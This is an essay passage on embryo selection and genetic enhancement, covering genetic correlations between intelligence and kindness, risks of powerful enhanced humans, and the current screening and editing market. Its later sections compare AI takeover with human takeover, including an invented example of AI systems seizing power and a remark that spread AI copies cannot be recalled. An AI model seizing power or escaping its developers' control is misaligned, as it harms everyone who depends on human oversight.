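The Infinitesimal reports that intelligence has genetic correlations of .21 with autism, .06 with anorexia, −.25 with conscientiousness, and −.10 with both extraversion and agreeableness. Education has positive genetic correlations with the same three personality traits, and with autism (.30), anorexia (.17) and schizophrenia (.10). Parents who select for education might therefore have children with noticeably different characters from those of parents who select for intelligence.

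The estimates for antisocial behaviour are more encouraging. In 2022 the Broad Antisocial Behavior Consortium pooled data on about 85,000 people and found that antisocial behaviour had genetic correlations of −.40 with intelligence and −.46 with years of schooling. *Charting the Cognitive Development of Children Using Adult "Polygenic g Scores"* reports that genetic scores for cognitive ability also weakly predict conduct problems and hyperactivity in children. American children with higher values on the newer commercial score had slightly fewer behaviour problems than others and no more autistic symptoms. That comparison was between families, so it may partly reflect better homes.

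These findings don't necessarily conflict. Studies of antisocial behaviour mostly measure fights, thefts, arrests and broken rules, which are often impulsive. Selection for intelligence could make people less likely to hit others, but also a little less inclined to give way to them or trust them. That would be good for public order, but it wouldn't do much about the patient, charming psychopaths Millidge worries about.

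There is also some direct evidence about political values. In a sample of over 300 families with biological or adopted children, siblings with higher scores for cognitive ability or education tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian than their brothers and sisters. The sample is small for this kind of research. Many people would welcome a shift in that direction, but conservative parents might see it as the value drift they had feared.

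### When small correlations add up

A single round of selection for IQ would have a tiny accidental effect on values. If the genetic correlation between IQ and a prosocial trait such as agreeableness were −.10, and both were equally heritable, a gain of 5 IQ points would lower that trait by about 0.03 standard deviations.

Iterated embryo selection could produce a much larger effect. Raising intelligence by six standard deviations, or 90 IQ points, would take 18 rounds at 5 points a round, if later rounds worked as well as the first. Shulman and Bostrom allow six months or less for each round, so the whole process might take nine years.

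With the same genetic correlation and equal heritability, the prosocial trait would fall by 6 × 0.1, or 0.6 standard deviations. If the trait follows a normal curve, the most callous 1% of people today are at least 2.33 standard deviations below the average. After the fall, that threshold would be 1.73 standard deviations below the new average, and about 4% of people would be at least that callous. The table shows how strongly this share depends on the genetic correlation.

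| Genetic correlation | Change in the prosocial trait | Share as callous as today's worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| −.25 | −1.5 SD | 20% |
| −.10 | −0.6 SD | 4% |
| 0 | none | 1% |
| +.10 | +0.6 SD | 0.2% |
| +.25 | +1.5 SD | 0.007% |

The rarest, most extreme levels of callousness would increase by the largest factor. With a correlation of −.10, people as callous as today's worst one in a million would become about 16 times as common. This should worry anyone who shares Persson and Savulescu's fear of a tiny minority. The effect would be smaller if the prosocial trait were less heritable. If it were half as heritable as intelligence, its average would fall by 0.42 standard deviations, and the 4% figure would drop to a little under 3%.

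A difference of only a tenth in the genetic correlation would therefore separate a population with four times as many callous people as today from one with no increase. Existing estimates aren't reliable enough to show which outcome to expect. Most come from unrelated people, and The Infinitesimal notes that genetic correlations within families may be smaller, in which case the side effects would be smaller too.

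If clinics had an equally good score for the prosocial trait, they could prevent the fall and keep almost all of the gain in intelligence. They would rank embryos lower when a higher intelligence score came with a lower prosocial score, just enough to keep the prosocial average steady. With a genetic correlation of −.10, the gain in intelligence would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.1²), a reduction of about half of one per cent, or less than half a point out of 90 IQ points. Even a correlation of −.25 would reduce the gain by only about 3 points.

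*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* describes selecting on several traits at once as strictly better than selecting on one, because it captures more benefits and avoids harmful side effects. But its main example combines intelligence with height, weight, diabetes, ADHD, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. None of these measures how the child would treat other people, and the available scores for traits that do are much worse than those for intelligence.

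### Selecting for kindness on purpose

Anomaly writes that genes strongly influence empathy and self-control, and twin studies support this. In 1986 Philippe Rushton and his colleagues gave questionnaires to 573 pairs of adult twins in Britain. Altruism scores had a correlation of .53 between identical twins and .25 between same-sex fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so doubling the difference between the correlations gives a rough heritability of 56%. In 2002 Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour and attributed 41% of the variation to genes.

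Heritability estimates are lower when researchers observe people's behaviour than when they use questionnaires. In a 2008 study, David Cesarini and colleagues had Swedish and American twins play a trust game for real money, and attributed only about 10% to 20% of the variation in their behaviour to genes. Part of the gap exists because one decision in a game is a noisy measure of character. But questionnaires may also measure how people like to see themselves.

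Clinics also couldn't select on everything that makes identical twins alike. In Rushton's study, the correlation for empathy was .54 between identical twins and .20, less than half that, between fraternal twins. This suggests that combinations of genetic variants affect empathy, in addition to each variant's separate effect. Identical twins share all of these combinations, but a polygenic score that adds up separate effects misses them.

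The largest genetic study of personality so far, by Ted Schwaba and colleagues in 2025, combined data on between 611,000 and 1.14 million people, depending on the trait. It found that common variants explained between 4.8% and 9.3% of the variance in each of the five main personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness, leaving most of it unexplained. The Infinitesimal cites a similar average of 6% for behavioural traits in childhood. A genetic score that captured everything common variants explain would let parents choosing among ten embryos raise one trait by between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, and real scores would achieve less.

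Schwaba and colleagues also compared siblings in a smaller sample of 51,000 people and found little sign that family background had distorted their results. Personality scores are weak, but most of what they capture is therefore probably useful for choosing between embryos. This is less certain for cognitive scores.

Selecting on a weak genetic score can still make a difference at the extremes. If everyone were a quarter of a standard deviation kinder, the share of people as callous as today's most callous 1% would fall by half. Parents would barely notice the change in any one child, but society would benefit from having 5,000 fewer very callous people among a million enhanced ones, if the score really measured callousness.

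That condition is hard to meet, because most genetic studies of personality rely on what people say about themselves. Suppose that real kindness and self-flattery contribute equally to the genetic differences in people's answers, and that different genes influence each. Half of any gain in scores from selection would then come from self-flattery. After many rounds, a clinic could produce people who were considerably kinder and also extraordinarily good at seeming kind. Schwaba and colleagues found similar genetic effects when people who knew the participants well rated them instead. This eases the concern about ordinary vanity, but does less to address the concern about people who can deceive their friends.

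The data also include few violent criminals or successful impostors, because studies recruit volunteers. A score for agreeableness therefore mainly distinguishes slightly kinder volunteers from slightly less kind ones, and the variants behind those differences may have little to do with severe psychopathy. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics*, a review article, adds that the link between a score and a trait may change with the environment. Genes that made people helpful in the twentieth century might have a different effect in a society run by their enhanced children.

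### How much variation would remain

Benson-Tilsen's imaginary "obedience quotient" allows for some rebels because it assumes that children designed for obedience would vary as much as other people, with a standard deviation of 15 points around their expected score of 130. That assumption suits a weak genetic predictor, which would leave nearly all the variation in place. With complete genetic knowledge and a heritability of 50%, designers could remove the genetic half of the variance, reducing the standard deviation to 10.6. The share of children scoring below 100 would then fall from 2.3% to 0.2%, and the share below 85 from one in 740 to about one in 90,000. Upbringing and luck would still produce some rebels, but a dictator could deal with them more easily because there would be fewer.

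The same arithmetic applies to kindness. If a population's average kindness rose by two standard deviations and its spread stayed the same, the number of people as callous as today's worst 1% would fall from 10,000 per million to about 8. That would be an enormous improvement, but it wouldn't eliminate such people.

A couple could not achieve a shift of two standard deviations by choosing once among ten embryos. Even with a genetic score that perfectly captured the effects of common variants, it would take about six or more rounds of selection. A clinic that could do this could also raise intelligence by a similar amount or more, so it would probably become possible to make people much kinder and much more intelligent at about the same time.

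### Where adding up stops working

All these calculations assume that each variant has the same effect whatever other variants a person carries. This assumption works surprisingly well within the ordinary range, and breeding shows that it can work far outside that range. Nautilus' *Super intelligent humans are coming* reports that breeders have changed some domesticated populations by as much as 30 standard deviations, and that broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. By analogy, it suggests that IQs above 1,000 might be possible, though it says such a number would probably be meaningless.

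Chicken breeders could watch every generation grow up and stop breeding from birds with weak legs or failing hearts. Iterated embryo selection would go through 18 generations in the laboratory before producing its first adult. The score would also become less accurate along the way. Many of its variants have no effect themselves and only mark a neighbouring variant that does, and each reshuffling of DNA separates some markers from their neighbours.

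Benson-Tilsen's *Downside risks of genomic selection* uses height to show how the additive model can fail. Robert Wadlow, who was almost nine feet tall, had circulation problems and died at 22. His height came from a hormonal abnormality, but it suggests that the human body can't cope with growing that tall. Any 50 variants for tallness might work well together, since ordinary circulation can serve a body a few centimetres taller. A thousand together could be fatal, and no study of people of ordinary height would reveal this.

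Values might fail in a similar way. Concern for others probably draws on several dispositions, such as sympathy, fear of punishment and a need for company. A variant that slightly weakened one of these could be harmless by itself, because the others would compensate, but a person who had many such variants, weakening all of them, could be left with no conscience. This is speculation, and the opposite could also be true, but researchers couldn't rule it out using additive scores.

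Selecting strongly for a good trait can also be dangerous. Benson-Tilsen warns that a trait associated with a worthwhile life among ordinary people may no longer be so at extreme levels. Someone six standard deviations above average in agreeableness might be unable to refuse any request, which would be dangerous if that person were a brilliant weapons designer whose friends had bad intentions.

Six standard deviations is well outside the range that researchers have data for, though no sharp line marks where the safe range ends. If the heritability of intelligence is 60%, a genetic gain of that size equals 7.7 standard deviations of genetic variation, which would occur in about one genome in 200 trillion. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived. The few people alive today with IQs near 190 presumably owe them partly to luck and upbringing, so even they don't have such genomes. The 4%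 figure in the worked example is therefore a first guess to start research from, and the additive model can't support a useful guess for an IQ of 300.

### What research on genes and values could find out

The accidental effect of selecting for intelligence is the easiest part to study. Researchers could calculate genetic scores for intelligence in pairs of siblings and check whether the sibling with the higher score treats other people better or worse. Suppose the two traits have a genetic correlation of −.10, each is 50% heritable, and the score explains 10% of the variance in intelligence. About 12,000 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the score's effect were only half as large within families, it would take about 47,000 pairs. Howe and colleagues already had siblings from nearly 78,000 families, so such a study is feasible.

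New money would help most if it went to good measures of how people behave, which most existing samples lack. Criminal records, reports from former colleagues and games played for real stakes would be harder to fake than a questionnaire, although none is perfect. With such measures, researchers could build scores that clinics could use to prevent accidental harm. Good scores for personality would probably need data on a few million people. The work would also raise the risk of a dictatorship using the same scores to select for obedience.

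Even with better genetics, researchers could predict little about what people believe from their genes. Twin studies find that genes influence how religious adults are but hardly affect which religion they belong to. Similarly, selection might make a child more inclined to feel sympathy or guilt, but parents and teachers would still have to teach the child whether foreigners, animals or unenhanced people deserve moral concern.

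This research also could not identify the rare person who would attempt something catastrophic. If one person in a million has that disposition, a study of five million people would include about five such people, too few to reveal which genetic variants they share.

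## How much harm enhanced humans could do

Researchers can't pick out in advance the one person in a million who would attempt a catastrophe, so it matters how much damage such a person could do. If an enhanced person and an equally capable AI system were equally likely to have bad values, the expected harm from each would depend on how quickly they could gain power and whether anyone could stop them or repair the damage. Kaarel's *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* gives most of the reasons to expect less harm from people.

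### Slow, expensive and living on the same planet

A person takes about two decades to grow up and can't be copied. With enough computers, someone can run a million copies of an AI system at once, whereas a person who wants a million helpers has to persuade or pay them. Enhanced people would also eat about as much as anyone else. Kaarel expects that someone with an IQ of 100 could stay in work for a long time, because enhanced people would remain expensive to create and keep alive. Cheap copies of an AI more capable than any human might leave that person with no work that anyone would pay for.

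Enhanced people would also need the same air, food and temperatures as everyone else, so they could hardly make the planet unlivable for others without harming themselves. Laws would often protect both groups. In Kaarel's example, a law that stops people from tricking the parents of an enhanced genius out of their property would also protect the Amish. But a shared environment also gives two groups something to fight over. People have wiped out many species that needed much the same climate and water, usually by taking their land.

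Enhanced humans' abilities would also be limited. Brain volume is hard to increase, whereas AI developers can add more computers. The existing gene pool contains a limited number of variants that raise intelligence, and Kaarel thinks it would be very hard to go beyond these by writing a better learning algorithm into DNA. Nobody can test a new brain design in a simulation, and experiments on children would be expensive and probably illegal.

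These limits may still leave room for a lot of harm. Millidge points out that even if nobody could exceed the most intelligent people ever, millions of people at that level would change the world almost as much as advanced AI. A limit on each person's ability also doesn't limit what a group of them could build. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an online essay on how human intelligence amplification might increase the danger from AI, suggests that very clever people would be drawn to AI research. It suggests some would do theoretical work that needs only ordinary computers and is very hard for regulators to detect.

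An enhanced person with bad values who built a powerful AI would escape nearly every limit on Kaarel's list, because the AI could make copies of itself and would not need to breathe. Better AI alignment might not help, since an AI that obeyed its maker would carry out bad orders too. Rules about who may build and run such systems would probably help more.

Harm from enhanced people is easier to repair than harm from AI in the long run, though often not in the short run. Developers can switch off a misbehaving model while they still control it, but they can't recall copies that have spread to other people's machines. Enhanced people would eventually die, and their advantages might fade over generations. If someone with a genetic advantage of 90 IQ points had children with an unenhanced partner, and genetic effects simply added up, the children would have an average advantage of 45 points.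 If their descendants also chose unenhanced partners, the great-grandchildren would have an average advantage of about 11 points. But enhanced people might prefer each other as partners, or pay to enhance their children again.

### Ten million a year

Millidge expects enhanced people to be numerous. IVF with a surrogate mother costs around $100,000, and spending on AI data centres is on the order of $1 trillion. The same spending would pay for 10 million enhanced babies a year, more than twice the number of babies born in the United States. Once they grew up, they could spend part of their earnings on producing more.

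The $100,000 is a guess about a process that doesn't exist yet. Clinics might have to create and screen thousands or millions of embryos for each child, which would cost more than ordinary IVF, but they could automate much of the work. Millidge hopes these two effects cancel out. A participant in the discussion of Kaarel's list expects a strongly enhanced embryo to eventually cost only $5,000 to $25,000. At $5,000, $1 trillion would pay for 200 million embryos a year, more than the roughly 130 million babies born worldwide.

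So the price of embryos may not be the main constraint. Each embryo also needs a womb, and Millidge's plan relies on artificial ones. As of late 2025, Millidge knew of no animal that had developed in one from fertilisation to birth. The children would also need people to look after them. If raising and educating a child costs $15,000 a year for 20 years, the total cost per person rises from $100,000 to $400,000, and $1 trillion a year pays for 2.5 million people instead of 10 million. With 10 million births a year, there would eventually be 180 million enhanced children under 18. At one adult for every four children, they would need 45 million carers, equal to more than a quarter of the American labour force.

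The comparison with data centres also leaves out the return on investment. A company that buys AI hardware can start selling its output within months. Money spent on enhancing an embryo would earn nothing for about 25 years. An investor who wanted 10% a year would then need almost $1.1 million back for every $100,000, but the enhanced person would owe the investor nothing, because nobody can own a person. Parents and governments are therefore more likely to pay for enhancement than the companies that now build data centres.

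Parents alone could still produce large numbers of enhanced humans. If one baby in a hundred worldwide were enhanced, there would be 1.3 million a year and 26 million after twenty years. Millidge's figure of millions is therefore plausible once the technology is common, though most parents might choose much milder enhancement than Millidge imagines. These children would also grow up in millions of different homes, so they would be less likely to all go wrong in the same way.

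### Could the others stop them?

The person who would hand the future to ten clones told Kaarel that the other enhanced people would deal with the 1% who might be psychopaths. If a million enhanced people differed independently in character, about 10,000 would be psychopaths, and almost never more than 10,400. For AI, the 1% would instead be the chance that every copy had bad values. A careless clinic would affect mainly its own patients, but the same person adds that one careless AI project can spoil things for everybody while the careful ones are still studying their models.

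The harm that the 10,000 psychopaths could do depends largely on what positions they reach. If psychopaths were ten times as likely as other enhanced people to reach powerful positions, they would hold about 9% of those positions. A board of twelve would then have a 69% chance of including at least one psychopath, but only about a one in 34,000 chance of having a psychopathic majority. The low chance of a majority is reassuring only if members are appointed independently, because a psychopath who chose the other eleven could easily get a majority.

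The decent majority would also need time to respond. They could probably expose a slow plot to take over a government, but might not be able to contain an engineered disease after its release. A decent majority therefore protects better against tyranny than against the sudden attacks that Persson and Savulescu fear.

The characters of enhanced people might not be independent either. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that a large first generation could form a close community whose members made the same mistakes and rarely criticised each other. The public might trust them too much and struggle to notice when they lied or to punish them when they broke the law. The main danger in such a community might be a shared indifference to outsiders, which a psychopath would find easier to exploit than to create.

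Psychologists know little about whether powerful people restrain each other or take each other's side. *Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 339 studies of how power affects people's treatment of others. Only four looked at how powerful people treat each other. Only one of those allowed a direct comparison with how they treat the powerless, and it divided 117 participants among 18 conditions, or six or seven in each.

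Feenstra and colleagues find support for both possibilities. Research on rivalry suggests that powerful people compete with each other because they want the same things, while research on group identity suggests that they favour their own kind. In experiments by Angus Hildreth and Cameron Anderson, powerful people working together fought more over status and shared less information than others did. If enhanced people behaved this way, they would get less done, but everyone else might be safer.

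### Would they become a separate species?

Enhanced people might unite more easily against everyone else if they saw themselves as a different kind of being, which is part of what worried Annas and colleagues. *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing* describes a similar fear from the historian Yuval Harari, who imagines a small class of "superhumans" dominating an underclass of "useless" people.

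Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, asks whether gene editing could split humanity into two species. Any two living people differ at about 3 million base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), or about one in every thousand. A living person and a Neanderthal would differ at about three in every thousand. Kornienko sets the threshold for a separate species lower, at two in every thousand, or 6 million base pairs, and thinks enhancement is very unlikely to reach even that. Making 10,000 single-letter edits would produce only a third of one per cent of the difference between two strangers.

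Whether two groups still have children together matters more than how many differences there are between them. This can change quickly. On one of the Galápagos Islands, some finches arrived from another island and bred with the locals. Their offspring had much larger beaks, which didn't attract local mates, and within two generations they were breeding only with each other. Enhanced people might similarly lose interest in unenhanced partners, but Kornienko expects enough exceptions to keep the groups mixed.

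Designers could instead create a separate species by altering the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other, or by rearranging chromosomes so that mixed couples could not have healthy children. Parents would have little reason to want this. Different parents would also want different traits for their children, such as musical talent, athletic ability or kindness, so the enhanced would not be a uniform group. Kornienko concludes that only a totalitarian government with control over reproduction could create a separate species. Even such a government might not try, since it would have to wait twenty years for its first "super-soldiers".

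This is convincing about species but less so about safety. Neanderthals had children with modern humans and still died out about 40,000 years ago. According to Kornienko, there is no substantial evidence that modern humans killed them on a large scale. They probably coped less well with a changing climate, competed less well for resources, and partly merged with modern humans. The physicist Stephen Hawking predicted that unimproved humans would "die out, or become unimportant", which could happen without a war.

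Groups of the same species have also treated each other terribly. Critics of enhancement point to what happened when people with much better technology met people without it. The Europeans who conquered the Americas were not biologically superior, and most of them were presumably ordinary soldiers and settlers rather than psychopaths.

Kornienko doubts that exceptional ability leads to supremacism, because mathematicians and professional athletes have not formed supremacist movements. But mathematicians don't command armies, and they depend on other people for their salaries. Hereditary aristocrats and slave-owners are a closer comparison, and many developed theories of their own superiority. Kornienko also accepts that the public might see enhanced people as a separate species whatever biologists said.

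Like Bostrom, a participant in the discussion of Kaarel's list expects a continuum, at least for the first few generations. The technology would spread slowly and visibly. Some parents would use it only to reduce their children's risk of disease, others would raise IQ a little, and a few would raise it as far as they could. Chance and upbringing would blur the differences further. A continuum would help, especially if governments made enhancement affordable, but people have divided continuous differences into sharp racial categories before.

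### What power does to people

Even people who started out with good values might behave worse if they became very powerful. It is hard to tell from history whether power corrupts people, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek power. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by choosing at random who gets power.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, reports two experiments with real money, one with 478 participants and one with 240. In the first, 162 business students were randomly chosen to lead one to three followers each, according to IBTimes UK's *High levels of testosterone can lead to corruption, say Swiss researchers*. Leaders decided how much everyone received and could take extra for themselves, but every 5 units they gained cost their followers 6 in total.

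Leaders behaved more corruptly when they had more followers, and also when they had more options for dividing the money. The second experiment followed leaders over several decisions. Those who scored higher on an honesty test took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Each unit a leader takes earns them an amount *l*. Once the leader has taken more than other people consider fair, each further unit also causes the leader psychological discomfort, *c*. Having more power reduces *c* but does not change *l*. The leader keeps taking as long as *l* is greater than *c*. For example, a leader who gains 5 from each unit will stop at the fair amount if *c* is 6, but will continue if power reduces *c* to 4.

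This is better evidence than most, but it comes from small sums and brief encounters. Feenstra and colleagues found that 82% of the studies they reviewed created power artificially, and fewer than 17% measured power people already had. Many experiments only ask participants to imagine having power or remember a time when they had it. Bendahan and colleagues point out that these participants may guess what the experimenter expects.

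Some of the effects also shrink when researchers repeat the work. *When those who know do share* reports experiments on whether power makes people withhold important information from their group. The correlation was .24 in the first experiment, .14 in the second and .09 in the third, and the last two were too small to distinguish from chance. In the third experiment, when participants had a goal for the group as a whole, powerful people shared as much as anyone else.

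Many psychologists now think that power mostly amplifies what people are already inclined to do. *Out of Control!?* cites an experiment in which powerful people behaved more antisocially when they thought of themselves as individuals than when they thought of themselves as members of a group. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, says that power can increase or decrease moral behaviour, and *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) links power to more helpful behaviour.

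If power amplifies existing character, choosing kind people and raising them well would help a great deal. If power also corrupts honest people, as it did in the Lausanne experiments, these measures would help less. Either way, it makes sense to limit how many people any one person controls and how much discretion that person has, the two things the Lausanne experiments varied. No experiment has tested what decades of power without accountability do to someone, and no ethics committee would approve one.

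### Would people or AI make worse rulers?

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) compares how humans and AIs might rule if restraint failed completely. It is a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note concerns ordinary people who use AI to take over the world, but much of its argument also applies to enhanced people.

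Davidson expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Much like Millidge, Davidson reasons that people have selfish drives and that developers have more control over what their systems learn. The incidents of 2026 make this expectation less reassuring than it was when Davidson wrote. Davidson also worries that future systems will train mostly on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness.

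But the average matters less than the values of those who would seize power. Suppose that people's values average 0 on a scale where higher is better, with a standard deviation of 1, and that AI systems' values average 1, with a standard deviation of 3 because nobody knows how they will turn out. If anyone below −2 would seize power, about 2% of people would do so, and their values would average −2.4. About 16% of AI systems would do so, and their values would average −3.6. In this invented example, the AI systems that would seize power would be worse rulers than the people who would, even though AI systems have better values on average.

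Davidson finds this picture too simple, because whether someone seizes power depends largely on whether they respect laws and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good their aims are. An AI could lack that respect and still want good things for people. A human who seizes power is likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and might also be vengeful or sadistic, while an AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to be cruel. Davidson also thinks a human ruler would be more likely to make enormous mistakes, and tentatively concludes that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

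The point about mistakes is weaker for enhanced people, who would presumably make fewer, but the point about cruelty still applies. A cleverer sadist could be much harder to overthrow. But Davidson notes that some people behave badly mainly to get ahead, and might behave better once they had everything they wanted.

### Extinction or domination

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter objected that AI would be much more likely to cause extinction, because hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI could have almost any goal, and many goals are incompatible with human survival. Someone replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed their help, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced everyone with machines he preferred. The first commenter thought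 that even tyrants want something from other people, if only their fear, and that machines would not satisfy that desire.

They also disagreed about how much the difference mattered. The person who raised Hitler's example thought a world in which a dictator has complete power over a few survivors was ethically not much different from extinction. The other commenter considered it far better, because the survivors might one day recover their freedom. If a dictatorship had a 1% chance of ending each year, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. Even 500 years would be a terrible interruption in a long future rather than the end of it. But rulers who used AI to enforce their decisions, or who found a way to stop ageing, might never lose power.

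Some people consider lasting cruelty worse than extinction. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion would prefer extinction to a ruler willing to inflict severe suffering. Elsewhere, a critic of enhancement considers everyone's death a very good outcome by comparison. This critic would want every enhanced child to be at least five standard deviations more empathetic than average and ten standard deviations less sadistic. No existing polygenic score for personality comes close to making that possible.

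An invented example shows how much the ranking matters. Suppose an AI takeover has an 80% chance of leading to extinction and a 20% chance of leading to permanent domination, while for a takeover by enhanced people the chances are 10% and 90%. Suppose also that a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. The table shows how much value each takeover would destroy on average.

| Value of permanent domination | Loss from AI takeover | Loss from takeover by enhanced people |
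|---|---|---|
| 50 (halfway between extinction and a good future) | 90 | 55 |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 100 | 100 |
| −100 (twice as great a loss as extinction) | 120 | 190 |

If both takeovers are equally likely, anyone who thinks extinction is worse than domination should therefore fear AI takeover more, and anyone who thinks domination is worse should fear enhanced people more. But Kaarel's reasons suggest that enhanced people are less likely to take over, even if they are just as likely as AI to have bad values. If enhanced people with bad values were only a tenth as likely as AI to take over, their expected loss in the last row would fall from 190 to 19, against 120 for AI. AI would then remain the greater danger however bad domination was, because AI takeover can also lead to domination.

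That changes if only human rulers would be cruel. Suppose AI rule were no worse than extinction. Although enhanced people are only a tenth as likely as AI to take over, they would then be the greater danger if their rule were more than eleven times as bad as extinction. People who think sadistic rule could be that bad have a strong reason to work on human alignment and to focus on preventing cruelty.

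## How much work done now can shape future designs

Someone who fears cruel enhanced rulers more than any AI might still see no point in funding research on enhanced people's values today. That research is useful only if it reaches the people who choose the embryos and raise the children and they are willing to act on it. Most of them won't make their choices for decades.

### Who would have to use the research

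A few companies train the most capable AI systems, and they train new ones frequently. A researcher at one of these companies who thinks of a better training method can try it on a small model the same week. If the company adopts the method, that improves every copy of its next model.

Nobody has that kind of influence over enhanced humans. Suppose researchers found a way to select for intelligence without making children more callous. If a fifth of clinics offered the method and a third of their clients wanted it, it would reach about 7% of enhanced children, and probably not the children of the parents others worry about most. Each family would decide separately, under laws that vary by country and change over time.

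Parents who receive a ranked list of embryos will often choose the top one, so a company that built a safeguard into its ranking would reach nearly all its customers. Only a handful of companies sell such rankings now, and persuading them may be no harder than persuading AI companies. But a safeguard they adopt in 2027 may not last until 2060, when other companies may be using other methods.

Patents give a few institutions similar influence over gene editing. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard developed two of the most precise editing techniques. Its licences "prohibit any use for human germline modification", according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). But patents usually last about twenty years, so these will expire before anyone is likely to attempt radical enhancement.

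### Selection for intelligence is already on sale

NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes the market for embryo screening as of May 2026. Herasight, a company in North Carolina, predicts embryos' height, body mass index, longevity and IQ as well as their health. Nucleus Genomics, in New York, predicts more traits, including eye colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. Customers pay as much as $50,000, plus the cost of IVF. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and helped create dozens or possibly hundreds of babies. None of the traits NPR lists concerns how a child will treat other people.

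Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November 2026 that Nucleus's model projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the best embryo would be about 7 points above the family average, which is near the top of the range for real scores. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported that Nucleus was still advertising intelligence predictions in December.

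Professional bodies object to polygenic embryo screening. Thompson's *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* cites the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which concluded in January 2026 that clinics should not use it at this time. The society can't stop American clinics from offering it.

Thompson runs the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates British clinics. Choosing embryos by polygenic score is unlawful in the UK, and according to papers for a June 2026 HFEA committee meeting (HFEA, 2026), the scores are informative about populations rather than individuals. But some British couples get around the ban by sending their embryos' genetic data to American companies (Progress Educational Trust, *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*). They can then ask their clinic for a particular embryo without saying why. Cristina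 Hickman, who founded a London clinic, can't imagine a judge making a patient accept a different embryo from the one she wants.

Laws against selecting embryos for character traits would be just as easy to evade. If a government banned selection for ruthlessness, a clinic would still see only which embryo the parents chose, not why. Rules for the companies that calculate embryos' genetic scores would work better, if the countries where those companies operate agreed to them.

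### Editing is further away

In 2025 three American start-ups were considering editing embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which promised at its launch to work only on severe inherited diseases, only in the United States and under independent ethical oversight. In September, Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was trying to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Preventive says it will publish all its findings and avoid clinical trials until the technology is proven safe, according to Business Standard. Bootstrap Bio is more open about enhancement, asking on its website why only the smart should have access to "smart genes".

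The medical market for embryo editing is tiny. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can produce several embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing is the only option when every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites an analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that found fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, told a conference in 2025 that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". Most people in the field would not go that far, but a company that wants many customers will have to offer more than cures for rare diseases.

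Gene-editing techniques are improving. In June 2026, Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, on three genes in human embryos. Palmgren (2026) explains in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* that the editing was efficient and caused no detectable large deletions at the target sites. That month, a second team used base editing to study a gene that embryos need for early development. The team warned that clinical use would first need rigorous ethical oversight and broad public support (Nature Asia, 2026).

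Egli's embryos still had unwanted edits elsewhere in the genome, and some were mosaics, in which different cells carry different edits. Mosaicism is hard to detect because a laboratory can safely remove only a few cells. If one cell in ten carried a harmful error, a sample of five cells would miss it 59% of the time. Raising intelligence substantially would take hundreds or thousands of edits rather than one or two.

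Experts disagree widely about when embryo editing might first be possible in the clinic. Berry thought a well-funded group working abroad could implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from ready. Three scientific and industry societies estimated that research on the risks alone would take much more than a decade. These estimates are for the first edited babies, not radically enhanced ones.

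Most countries with a policy on heritable editing forbid it. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey, found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021, after the He Jiankui affair. The United States relies on a provision that Congress adds to its spending bills every year, which stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. If Congress left it out one year, companies could apply to run such trials. The Wall Street Journal has reported that one company, Preventive, was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

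### When enhanced adults could matter

Millidge estimates that the technology for mass-producing radically enhanced people is 15 to 30 years away. The children would then need about 20 years to grow up, and more time to achieve anything important. Millidge's total is at least 40 to 50 years, which means roughly 2065 to 2075. A few years earlier, a supporter of embryo selection reached a similar date on LessWrong by allowing ten years to develop powerful techniques and thirty for the children to become influential researchers. On that schedule, they could help make advanced AI safe only if it arrived in 2062 or later.

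Most AI forecasters expect it much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its estimates considerably in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

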